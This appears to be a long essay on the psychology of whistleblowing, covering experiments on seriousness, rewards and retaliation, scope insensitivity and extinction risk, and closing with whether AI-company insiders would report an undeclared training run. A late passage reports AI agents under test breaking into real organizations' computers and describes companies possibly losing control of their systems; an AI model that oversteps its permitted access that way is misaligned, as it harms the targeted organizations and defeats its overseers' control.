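If people subtract the cost of reporting from the seriousness of the wrong, a reward should make them more willing to report any wrong, because it offsets the cost. Andon, Free and colleagues (2018) tested this with professional accountants in *The Impact of Financial Incentives and Perceptions of Seriousness on Whistleblowing Intention*. The accountants considered a financial reporting fraud and said whether they would report it to an outside authority, either with no reward or with a reward if the authority's action against the company succeeded.

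Andon and colleagues found that accountants who thought a fraud more serious were more willing to report it, whether or not they could earn a reward. The reward made a difference only when the fraud seemed less serious. Clinton Free, one of the researchers, told UNSW BusinessThink in *Why come forward with information on a fraud?* that when seriousness is high, "people seem to whistleblow almost regardless of whether there's a financial incentive".

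This favours an interaction, but in the opposite direction from Masser and Brown's. In their experiment, personal consequences mattered when the wrong was serious, whereas among the accountants they mattered when it was less serious. Retaliation and rewards may work differently. An employee who believes that a fraud is ruining investors may not need a bonus to report it, but may still fear losing his job.

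In practice, the largest rewards are for large frauds. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) gives the example of the US tax authority, which pays a reward only if the amount in dispute is at least $2 million. If Andon and colleagues are right, such a rule may often offer money to people who would have reported without it. But employees may not find a large tax debt very serious, because they cannot picture anyone suffering from it.

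Money can also weaken other motives, an effect psychologists call motivational crowding. ThinkAdvisor's *Financial Incentives Can Discourage Whistleblowing* (2017) describes research by accounting scholars who concluded that awards can delay reports of fraud by displacing people's moral reasons for coming forward. If a scheme sets a minimum amount, employees also have a reason to wait until the fraud is large enough to qualify.

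Two laboratory experiments give more support to the sum. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) had participants decide whether to report a manager who broke the law in a way that helped the firm and harmed society. Rewards made people more likely to report in every condition, and Butler and colleagues found no substantial crowding out. Public scrutiny raised reporting in some conditions and lowered it in others, depending on whether the public could see the harm. The prospect of public judgment may therefore support an insider less when nobody else can see the danger than when the insider can point to injured people.

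Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared rewards, commands to report, and fines for insiders who stayed silent. All three raised the probability of reporting, and fines raised it most. A fine adds a cost to silence instead of a benefit to reporting, and it may work better than a reward because people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it.

Rewards and retaliation can also interact. *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay* reports that when the threat of retaliation was low, money increased people's trust in the organization, and through it their intention to report. When the threat was high, money had no significant effect on trust. If people simply added up the costs and benefits of reporting, a payment should offset a threat by the same amount however large the threat is. The result makes sense if people see an offer of money as a trick when it comes from an employer who punishes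 complainants.

### Why a sum can look like an interaction

Masser and Brown's findings may conflict less with those of Andon and colleagues than they seem to. Ratings and probabilities have upper and lower limits, so the same change in cost will have less effect on people who are almost certain to report or almost certain to stay silent.

Suppose the chance that someone reports depends on the sum, or score, through a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that researchers often use for yes-or-no decisions: chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). In the table, where all the scores are invented, removing a threat of retaliation raises the score by 2 for every wrong.

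| Wrong | Chance of reporting under threat | Chance with no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (score rises from −5 to −3, invented) | 1% | 5% |
| Middling (score rises from −1 to 1, invented) | 27% | 73% |
| Very serious (score rises from 3 to 5, invented) | 95% | 99% |

Cost has the same weight in all three rows, yet removing the threat raises reporting by 46 percentage points for the middling wrong and by about 4 for each of the other two. A small experiment would detect only the large change. If Masser and Brown's serious white-collar cases were near the middle of this curve and their minor ones near the bottom, retaliation would seem to matter only for serious wrongs. If Andon and colleagues' less serious fraud was near the middle and their more serious one near the top, rewards would seem to matter only for less serious wrongs. Both results are therefore compatible with either a simple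 sum of seriousness and cost or an interaction between them.

### How cost can change perceived seriousness

All of these formulas treat seriousness and cost as separate, but each can affect the other. Reporting a more serious wrong may carry a greater risk of retaliation, because the people responsible have more to lose. The risk may also be smaller. Wise and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which managers found whistleblowing more acceptable when the wrongdoing was serious, which could make them less likely to retaliate.

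The cost of reporting can also change how serious a wrong seems. People who fear for their jobs may persuade themselves that the wrong is minor, which is consistent with Rest's scheme.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of cost lowers perceived seriousness by 0.3 points. The heater engineer would rate the injuries at 8 if reporting had no cost, but at a cost of 5 she rates them at 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. Under the threshold formula she now stays silent, because 6.5 is below 7. If a researcher asked her why, she could honestly answer that the matter was not serious enough and that she never thought about her job. The researcher would then record low seriousness as the reason for her silence, even though the cost of reporting had caused it.

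If she subtracted cost from seriousness, she would still report, since 6.5 − 5 = 1.5 (invented figures), but cost would have counted twice. A researcher who entered her ratings of seriousness and cost into one analysis would attribute to seriousness an effect that came from cost.

Ayers and Kaplan's students show a faint sign of this. Those who thought the hotline more costly to use tended to think the consultants' plan less serious (a correlation of −0.29). But perceived seriousness was almost uncorrelated with the cost of telling management (−0.08), and students who thought the plan trivial may have thought it not worth the trouble of a call. Ayers and Kaplan asked about seriousness only once because they assumed that the reporting channel would not affect it. Researchers could test the idea by randomly warning some participants about retaliation before everyone rates the same wrong.

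### Justifying a report and regretting silence

People can justify silence by playing down a wrong, but they can also talk themselves into reporting it. In some whistleblowing research, "rationalization" refers to this second process. An observer may tell himself that the law will protect him, that he can stay anonymous, that his colleagues will support him, or that he will be helping the victims.

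In 2018, 157 employees of Indonesian tax offices read a case of wrongdoing and rated its seriousness, the likely threats, their reasons for reporting, and their intention to report inside the organization, outside it, or anonymously. Threats had a larger effect than seriousness on all three intentions. For internal reports, the coefficients were −0.40 for threats and 0.29 for seriousness. For external reports, they were −0.26 and 0.09.

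Seriousness mattered much more to employees who gave themselves strong reasons to report. For internal reports, the coefficient for seriousness was roughly 0.66 among employees one standard deviation above the average on rationalization, and about −0.07 among those one standard deviation below. This suggests that seriousness may not affect the decision of an employee who can find no good justification for reporting.

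The researchers also concluded that rationalization eases the fear of threats, but their figures suggest the opposite. The coefficient for threats was about −0.65 among people high on rationalization and −0.16 among those low on it, perhaps because people who had thought hardest about reporting had also thought hardest about what could happen to them. Only about 15% of the employees who received the questionnaire gave usable answers, and the researchers did not test whether threats mattered more for serious wrongs than for minor ones.

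People may also report because they expect to regret staying silent. Anticipated regret discourages silence, much as Schmolke and Utikal's fines did, and it should rise with seriousness. Khan, Saeed and colleagues (2022) looked for this in *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a survey of 354 employees of telecom companies in Islamabad. They asked about seriousness and threats first, about regret and rationalization a month later, and about the intention to report a month after that. The gaps made it harder for employees simply to match their later answers to their earlier ones.

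Khan and colleagues' data poorly support their conclusion that seriousness affects intention partly through regret. They estimated this indirect effect at −0.07, which means that regret made people less willing to report. They measured seriousness by asking employees which of 14 kinds of wrongdoing they had seen in the past year, which captures how much wrongdoing they had witnessed rather than how serious they thought it was. Rationalization also weakened the link between seriousness and intention, whereas it strengthened that link among the Indonesian tax staff.

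The idea is still plausible, and it applies differently to the two engineers. The heater engineer can easily imagine reading about the next injured customer and knowing she could have prevented the injury. The AI engineer will probably expect never to find out whether his silence did harm.

### Whether cost ever stops mattering

None of the experiments described here found a level of seriousness above which the cost of reporting stops mattering. Andon and colleagues came closest, but they varied a reward, and people who would report without payment may still need protection from retaliation. Masser and Brown found that retaliation had its clearest effect on the reporting of a serious kind of wrong, which is the opposite of what such a threshold would produce.

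The designs could hardly have found a level of seriousness above which cost stops mattering. With only two levels of seriousness, researchers can see whether cost matters more at one than at the other, but not where its effect begins or ends. They would need perhaps five or six levels, each with a high and a low cost, and enough participants to measure the effect of cost at every level. They would also need wrongs much graver than a $300,000 overcharge. Someone who would keep quiet about that to save her job might report a wrong that she believed would kill people.

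Even then, researchers would have to define what it means for cost to stop mattering. In the logistic example, a threat lowers the chance of reporting a very serious wrong only from 99% to 95%. With 100 witnesses, the threat makes almost no difference. But if only one person knows about the wrong, the threat raises the chance that it goes unreported from about 1% to 5%, which is a large increase when the wrong could kill many people.

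## Why very large, uncertain or distant harms can seem less serious

When a harm is enormous but only possible, an observer's sense of its seriousness may not increase in proportion to its size. Most whistleblowing scenarios do not involve harms of this kind.

### Ten certain deaths or a 1% chance of everyone's

Suppose an observer learns that a mine will certainly kill ten strangers next month, and that a laboratory's project has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, at some unknown date. With about 8 billion people alive, the project's expected death toll is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. Under expected value theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, the project is 8 million times as serious as the mine. Many people would probably still hesitate over which is more serious, and some would say the mine.

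Hardly anyone would call the mine more serious if the project were certain to kill everyone, or if the mine also had only a 1% chance of killing its ten people. People can see that 8 billion is more than ten, but they hesitate because they have to weigh the number of deaths against the probability, for victims they cannot picture and at a date nobody knows.

Psychologists have mostly studied these features one at a time, measuring donations, ratings or support for policies. None of the experiments below on large or distant harms measured whether anyone reported a wrong. They are evidence about perceived seriousness, and even that evidence needs some caution, because O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) list donations among the areas where people's intentions and behaviour differ.

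### How concern grows with the number of victims

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Similarly, in prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. One paper reported that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes an attempt to replicate that paper.

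The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators think concern can even fall as the number of victims rises. For *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to a hungry child shown in a photograph. Students who saw one child offered 37.7 kronor on average, and those who saw two offered 26.3. When real money was involved, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, a smaller difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. In another experiment, 107 students gave an average of 24.9 kronor to one child, 23.4 to two and 21.3 to eight.

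Presenting the children as a family removed the decline. Students offered 20.0 kronor to eight unrelated children but 32.1 to eight from one family, about the same as to a single child (31.8). Each group had only about 26 students, but the result fits Västfjäll and colleagues' preferred explanation, that people find it easier to feel for a single unit than for a collection.

Scope insensitivity alone could lead someone to choose the mine. The project could kill 800 million times as many people, but the chance is 1%, so it seems less serious if 8 billion deaths feel less than 100 times as bad as ten. That happens if concern rises by less than about 68% with each tenfold increase in deaths. For someone who feels that an accident with 100 deaths is one and a half times as bad as one with ten, the rise is only 50%.

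Research on punishment bears more directly on how serious a wrong seems than research on charity does. In three studies by Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell, people judged a wrong as less bad when it had more victims (Kellogg School of Management, *The 'scope-severity paradox'*, 2010). Participants also recommended less punishment for crimes with more victims, according to the abstract in *Scope insensitivity in juries*. Nordgren and McDonnell found the same pattern in ten years of real jury verdicts, but the verdicts are weaker evidence than the experiments because cases with many victims differ in other ways. For example, a company that exposes a thousand people to a chemical may have done each of them less provable harm than a company whose machine kills one worker.

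The effect of the number of victims also depends on what people compare. Geiser (2022), in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, proposes that people who have judged a lesser wrong readily condemn a worse one more strongly, but people who judge the worse wrong first are reluctant to condemn the lesser one less. Someone who has just thought about the mine may therefore rate the project differently from someone who considers it alone.

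### Victims nobody can identify

The ten people at the mine are strangers but still particular people, whereas a 1% risk to everyone has no particular victims yet. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether this difference matters when people know nothing else about the victims. In their lab experiment, students each received $10, half lost it in a card draw, and those who kept theirs could give some to a student who had lost. In one version, givers drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and in the other they drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who the recipient was.

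Givers who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12. Small and Loewenstein then asked 234 people around Pittsburgh to donate part of a $5 payment to build a house for a needy family. People gave $2.93 when they read in the letter that the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when they read that it had not yet chosen. The gaps were about 0.6 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.26 for the house donations. The laboratory result is less secure than it looks because they assigned students to the two versions in blocks of ten, so anything peculiar to one session could have affected it.

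Small and Loewenstein list four possible reasons why identified victims might attract more help: they are more vivid; their fate is certain rather than probable; people judge their case after the event, when blame is easier to assign; and they make up the whole group at risk. Earlier research strongly supported only the last reason, which resembles Jones's concentration of effect. A disease that kills all 100 people in a group seems worse than one that kills 100 people across a country. On that reasoning, human extinction should seem as grave as any harm, since it would kill everyone in the group, but a 1% chance of it is only a small risk to each person.

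*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported larger donations for an identified child than for statistical victims, but later research has cast doubt on the whole effect. FORRT's entry on the study in its online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, which failed, with an estimated effect of zero. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. That is a quarter of the effect of lung disease in the flour dust experiment. The effect seemed reliable mainly in particular conditions, such as when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph and suffering from poverty.

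Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a preprint from VU Amsterdam that reached a similar conclusion. The effect did not replicate in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known. The preprint had not yet been peer reviewed.

These failures to find an effect are weaker evidence against scope insensitivity than against the identifiable victim effect. If donors give the same amount to eight children as to one, the expected fall in donations has not appeared, but concern still has not risen with the number of children.

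### Small probabilities

The laboratory's project has a 99% chance of killing nobody, and people seem to find the prospect of no deaths attractive. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students to choose between two plans for dealing with a derailed train that was leaking poison. One plan had equal chances of 60 deaths and 40 deaths, an expected 50. The other had equal chances of 150 deaths and none, an expected 75. About half chose the second plan, and many of them gave the chance that nobody would die as their reason. When that plan's better outcome was one named engineer's death instead of no deaths, only 34% chose it, although its expected deaths were just 0.5 higher.

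Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. In 1992 they fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the probability, w(p) is the weight people give it, and γ was about 0.69 for losses. People therefore treat a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%. If observers treat the laboratory's project this way, it should seem worse to them than if they judged it by expected value. They would choose the mine only if each tenfold increase in deaths raised their concern by less than about 44%, instead of less than 68%.

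Some people treat a small probability as zero. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey reported in 1993 that when participants in an experiment could buy insurance against a 1% chance of losing money, their bids fell into two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the expected loss. If people are divided in the same way about a possible catastrophe, some may find it alarming and others may dismiss it, even though they all accept that its probability is 1%.

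How people learn of a risk also affects how seriously they take it. In experiments that Hertwig, Barron and colleagues published in 2004, people who read the probabilities gave rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learned them by trying the options gave rare outcomes too little. Part of the reason for the underweighting is that small samples often miss rare events. If a valve fails in 1% of homes, a technician who has visited 50 homes has a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of never having seen it fail. Experience can't help people judge the risk of human extinction, because no one alive can have seen it happen, whatever its probability.

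### Harm that comes later

Economists usually discount a future harm by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the harm occurs. At 5% a year, ten deaths a century from now count as about 0.08 of a death today.

Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked roughly 3,000 American households in the early 1990s to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply a discount rate of about 7.4% a year over 25 years but only 3.9% over a century. People apparently discount the first few decades steeply and the later ones much less.

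People's answers about the value of present and future lives may partly reflect how researchers asked. In 2003, Shane Frederick found that different ways of asking gave very different discount rates for future lives. Respondents may also have doubted that a programme would save people a century from now, but that doubt is no reason to think a later death matters less.

Delay alone can hardly explain why someone would choose the mine. If future deaths are discounted at 5% a year, the project's 80 million expected deaths would have to be about 326 years away to count for less than ten deaths today. Delay could still matter indirectly if a harm with no date is harder to imagine and easier to put off thinking about.

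### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only the second war would also end humanity's possible future.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in the expected order then judged which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the step from 80% to 100% as finding extinction uniquely bad. They repeated the study with 855 Americans.

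| What participants read | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors would have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. More people found extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterility versions, which should arouse less sympathy for immediate victims, although the American result for sterility was not quite significant. Oxford students answered much like the public, with 37% giving this answer in the basic version and 77% in the version with the happy future. Among people who regarded reducing existential risk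 as the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

A catastrophe that killed 80% of today's population would kill 6.4 billion people, and killing the rest would add 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths should say that the first 80% is worse. The low figures in the basic version are therefore not scope insensitivity in the usual sense. The participants were leaving out future people, and philosophers disagree about how much the loss of people who would never exist matters. The prompt may also have suggested which answer the researchers expected. But a reminder a few sentences long changed about a quarter of the British answers, so many participants probably had no settled view.

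People think human extinction would be bad, and most do not consider it far-fetched. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. When asked how likely extinction would have to be to become society's highest priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%. By the American median, a 25% chance of extinction, or about 2 billion expected deaths, would not be enough to make it the highest priority.

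Answers also depended on how the question was asked. When Americans were asked about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked reducing extinction risk sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median probability required for extinction then fell from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave preventing extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare than before. A 10–15 minute lesson in expected value did not change priorities either. Perhaps people doubt that spending more would help much. Most participants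 believed that the risk can be reduced, but they may have thought the reduction would be tiny.

### Climate change as the closest studied case

Climate change is a real harm that is large, gradual and spread over many people, and researchers have studied judgments of it for longer than judgments of extinction. *Climate Change and Moral Judgement* (Markowitz and Shariff, 2012) reviews reasons why it fails to produce strong moral intuitions. Climate change is abstract and complex, nobody intends it, and people resist feeling guilty about it. Uncertainty leaves room for wishful thinking, some people associate the issue with a political group they dislike, and much of the harm seems far away in time and place.

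Their account is consistent with Yale polling, reported in The Psychologist, in which fewer than 35% of people saw climate change as a moral issue. The figure is now old, and it cannot show which of the six reasons is responsible. It also doesn't measure how serious people think climate change is, since someone who thinks of it as an engineering problem may still consider it extremely serious.

A more direct test by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, published in 2024, compared 11 short interventions among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change seem less distant strengthened people's belief in it the most, but only by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. Distance therefore seems to matter,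 but a brief exercise can hardly remove it, and changes in people's stated views may not affect their behaviour.

Climate change is a limited comparison for harm caused by a hidden act. According to Terry's *How do you make an effective moral case for climate action?*, Markowitz explained that moral judgment is attuned to intentional acts that harm identifiable victims. Climate change lacks both the intention and the identifiable victims, but an organization that conceals a dangerous project has at least acted deliberately, as the manager of the flour mill did.

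### Feeling less serious and being less serious

All of this concerns how serious a harm feels. How serious it is depends on moral argument and evidence about the harm, and no survey of the public can settle that. Grist's *Why climate change doesn't spark moral outrage and how it could* makes this distinction for climate change, which we can recognize as a great wrong by reasoning even though we "do not instinctively feel it as one". The fact that a harm arouses little feeling doesn't show that it is minor, nor does a psychological explanation of why people neglect a speculative danger show that the danger is grave.

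There are good reasons to give speculative harms less weight. An engineer can estimate a valve's failure rate from returned heaters, but there are no past human extinctions to count. In Coleman and colleagues' experiment, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 12% without the lesson in expected value and 5% with it, although the lesson contained no new facts about extinction. Estimates that change this much without new facts deserve less trust than a count of failed valves.

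A second reason is that large stakes are easy to invent. If a stranger claims, without evidence, that a factory has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, multiplying that chance by the world's population gives about 8,000 expected deaths. An observer who accepted every such claim would never have time to deal with the mine. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Stopping the laboratory's project could also do harm, for example by delaying a vaccine that might prevent a different catastrophe.

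On Scanlon's view, the mine's victims also have the stronger complaint, at least beforehand, because each of them faces certain death, while each person threatened by the project faces only a 1% risk.

Uncertainty would have to reduce the estimated probability enormously before the expected harm became small. If only one in a hundred warnings like the laboratory's is sound and the rest are groundless, the chance of catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.01%, which still leaves 800,000 expected deaths. To bring the expected deaths below ten, the chance would have to be less than one in 800 million. An observer who says that nobody knows the probability cannot consistently be that sure it is tiny. Pascal's mugging is a good reason to dismiss a stranger's bare assertion, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a 1% estimate from people who have examined the project and can explain how it might go wrong.

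Careful discounting for weak evidence also does not explain why answers depend on the order of questions. Thinking first about a city of one million halved the probability at which people would make extinction the top priority, although the city has no bearing on how reliable the estimates are. Waiting for better evidence is sensible when a valve may be faulty, but less sensible when the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself.

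Doubt about the probability may also matter less for some decisions than for others. Shutting down the laboratory on a 1% estimate would be costly if the estimate is wrong. Asking an independent expert to examine the project costs far less, so an observer could reasonably think the risk is serious enough to investigate without being sure it is serious enough to stop the work.

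## Whether catastrophic AI risk seems serious enough to insiders

Engineers at AI companies differ from the members of the public whom researchers have asked about extinction, because they work on the technology, many have argued about its dangers for years, and they would lose more than most people by reporting their employer. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or comparable harm, would be enough to make these engineers report a breach. There is still an argument to be made from whistleblowing research, and it can be partly checked against what AI staff have said and done since 2024.

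### The argument that few insiders will report

A pessimist could argue like this:

1. People are more likely to report a wrong if it seems serious to them.
2. How serious a wrong seems depends on Jones's six components of moral intensity.
3. Catastrophic AI risk is very high on magnitude of consequences but low or disputed on most of the other components.
4. Reporting costs insiders in AI a great deal.
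5. Therefore few insiders will report wrongdoing that adds to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Even if the first four statements are all true, they show only that an AI insider is less likely to report than someone who sees obvious victims and has little to lose, not how likely the insider is to report. In the 1992 federal survey, half of the observers reported what they had seen, although the most common complaint was waste, which also has no obvious victims.

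Premise 1 has good support, but seriousness had only a moderate effect in the flour dust experiment. If its effect is moderate, a weak sense of seriousness should reduce reporting only moderately.

Premise 1 also concerns wrongdoing, which is different from risk. The AI engineer would be reporting that his employer had hidden a training run above an agreed limit, and he might think the concealment serious but the danger remote. An employee who is terrified of the technology but has seen nobody break a rule has no wrongdoing to disclose, so she can only give a warning.

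The six components of moral intensity do not count equally, which is a problem for premise 2. Kusyk and Schwartz found that only magnitude of consequences and social consensus were consistently associated with ethical decisions. The undeclared run scores as high as possible on magnitude, so if they are right, the pessimist's case depends mostly on whether insiders agree that the run is wrong.

### Scoring the undeclared training run

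The table shows how two engineers who know the same facts about the run might score it, on the same 1-to-5 scale as the forged safety test. The scores are rough judgments.

| Component | An engineer who doubts the danger | An engineer who fears a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | 5: the worst case is everyone's death | 5: the same |
| Social consensus | 2: colleagues dispute both the danger and the limit | 4: the people he respects share his fear and support the limit |
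| Probability of effect | 1: almost certainly nothing will happen | 2: AI as a whole is dangerous, but this is one run |
| Temporal immediacy | 1: decades away, if ever | 4: within a few years |
| Proximity | 2: no victims to picture | 4: his own family |
| Concentration of effect | 1: spread over everyone | 1: the same |
| Total | 12 | 20 |

The forged test scored 26 when the heater engineer counted the injured customers and 18 when she counted every household at risk. The worried AI engineer's score of 20 falls between them, and the doubtful engineer's score of 12 is below both. So premise 3 holds for only some insiders, depending mostly on what they expect to happen.

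Both engineers rate magnitude 5 because Jones separated the size of a harm from its probability. One can object that they should rate the run itself rather than the catastrophe it might lead to. A model trained slightly above the limit may be barely more dangerous than a legal one, and an engineer who believes this could reasonably rate the run's magnitude 1 or 2.

The worried engineer has some evidence of social consensus on his side. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, and one of his seniors agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".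 Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale also listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. This is weaker evidence than Hubinger's post, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

Jones's social consensus component, however, is agreement that an act is wrong. Insiders who agree that AI could kill everyone still disagree about whether building it is wrong. Hubinger, for example, stayed at Anthropic. Others in the industry reject the fear altogether. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia regards it as a distraction.

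The agreement on training limits could help here. Two engineers who disagree about how dangerous a model is may still both think their country should not secretly break its promise. The breach, which is what an engineer would report, would then score higher on consensus than the danger.

### How likely insiders think a catastrophe is

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%. AI has changed a great deal since then. The survey also covered published researchers in general, so it cannot show what staff at the leading companies think.

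Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise note that experts disagree about the probability of severe harms. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. This is only one person's estimate, and people who post such figures publicly are probably more worried than their average colleague.

Even on his estimate, the undeclared run is unlikely to do harm, because the estimate covers all AI development. Suppose the decade has 1,000 large training runs (an invented number) and the 10% is spread evenly over them. Each run would have a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, or 800,000 expected deaths, vastly more than any faulty heater could cause. But someone thinking about this run rather than AI in general would still be 99.99% confident that it will hurt nobody. The danger would probably be concentrated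 in the largest runs, so an oversized run probably carries more than an even share of the risk.

An important objection to premise 3 is that AI companies attract people who take such numbers seriously. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, an early Anthropic employee who quit that year, writes that he joined largely because he believed the company's founders understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Employees like him resemble the respondents in Schubert and colleagues' study who considered existential risk the most important cause. Most of those respondents found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

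Not everyone at these companies takes the risk this seriously. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the risk, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed his post in Turkish). He may have generalised from the colleagues he knew. But the engineers who run the computing clusters and would notice an oversized run are not necessarily the people who joined to work on safety.

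In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of real organizations while companies were testing the agents. These incidents made some of the danger less abstract. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how Coxon called an outside investigation of the best-known incident "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned days later.

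These incidents raise the probability and immediacy of intrusions, which now have identifiable victims. They raise the probability of extinction much less, because killing everyone would take far more than breaking into a company's servers. An engineer can still learn from them that a company may lose control of its own systems without noticing. If he thought this was the first step in most accounts of catastrophe, he could reasonably raise his estimate of the risk, though nobody can say by how much.

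### Near in time and close to home

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI researchers far better than human ones might or might not arrive within a year. An engineer who believes either forecast would score the run much higher on immediacy than one who thinks of advanced AI as a problem for his grandchildren.

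Expecting danger soon can also discourage a report. If the heater engineer's regulator takes a year to act, a report still prevents later injuries. An AI engineer who expects a dangerous system within a year may think any investigation would finish too late.

The proximity score is as high as it can be if the engineer thinks of himself as a potential victim. Victims in most whistleblowing cases are customers, investors or taxpayers, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would also kill him and his children.

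This makes the risk feel more serious, but it gives him little selfish reason to report. Suppose his report would certainly stop the run and so lower the chance of everyone's death by the 0.01 percentage points in the example above. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. For a family of four, the report is worth about 4 × $13 million × 0.0001, or $5,200. Losing their jobs would cost most AI engineers far more. Nearly all of the benefit, 800,000 expected lives, would go to strangers. He therefore needs to care about other people to have enough reason to report, just as the heater engineer does.

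There is very little evidence that concentration of effect influences reporting, so it matters little that catastrophic AI risk scores low on it. Pessimists can make their case most easily on this factor, because a harm to everyone is as dispersed as a harm can be.

### What a report costs an AI insider

AI employees receive much of their pay as equity, a share in the company that they earn over time. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign an agreement not to criticise it. By refusing, he risked about $2 million in equity he had already earned, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative.

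The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees became millionaires when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. An engineer with several million dollars in shares he can sell can afford to lose his job, so the share sale may have made reporting less of a financial risk for long-serving staff. It also raised the amount that newer staff stand to lose if they are dismissed before they own their shares outright.

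Confidentiality agreements also make reporting riskier. According to The Information, Kokotajlo refused to accept an OpenAI policy under which departing staff would lose their vested equity unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI has since removed the policy. In July 2024, insiders complained that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to seek permission before speaking to the authorities (Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as model designs that a competitor could copy. The AI engineer would have to work out which facts in the computing records he may show to an inspector, and a mistake could expose him to a lawsuit.

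Anonymity may help less than it would in a larger industry. AIWI lists a February 2026 account from unnamed insiders that OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents to identify who could have leaked information to reporters. Perhaps only 20 people at the AI engineer's company know about the undeclared run, and an investigator could question all of them.

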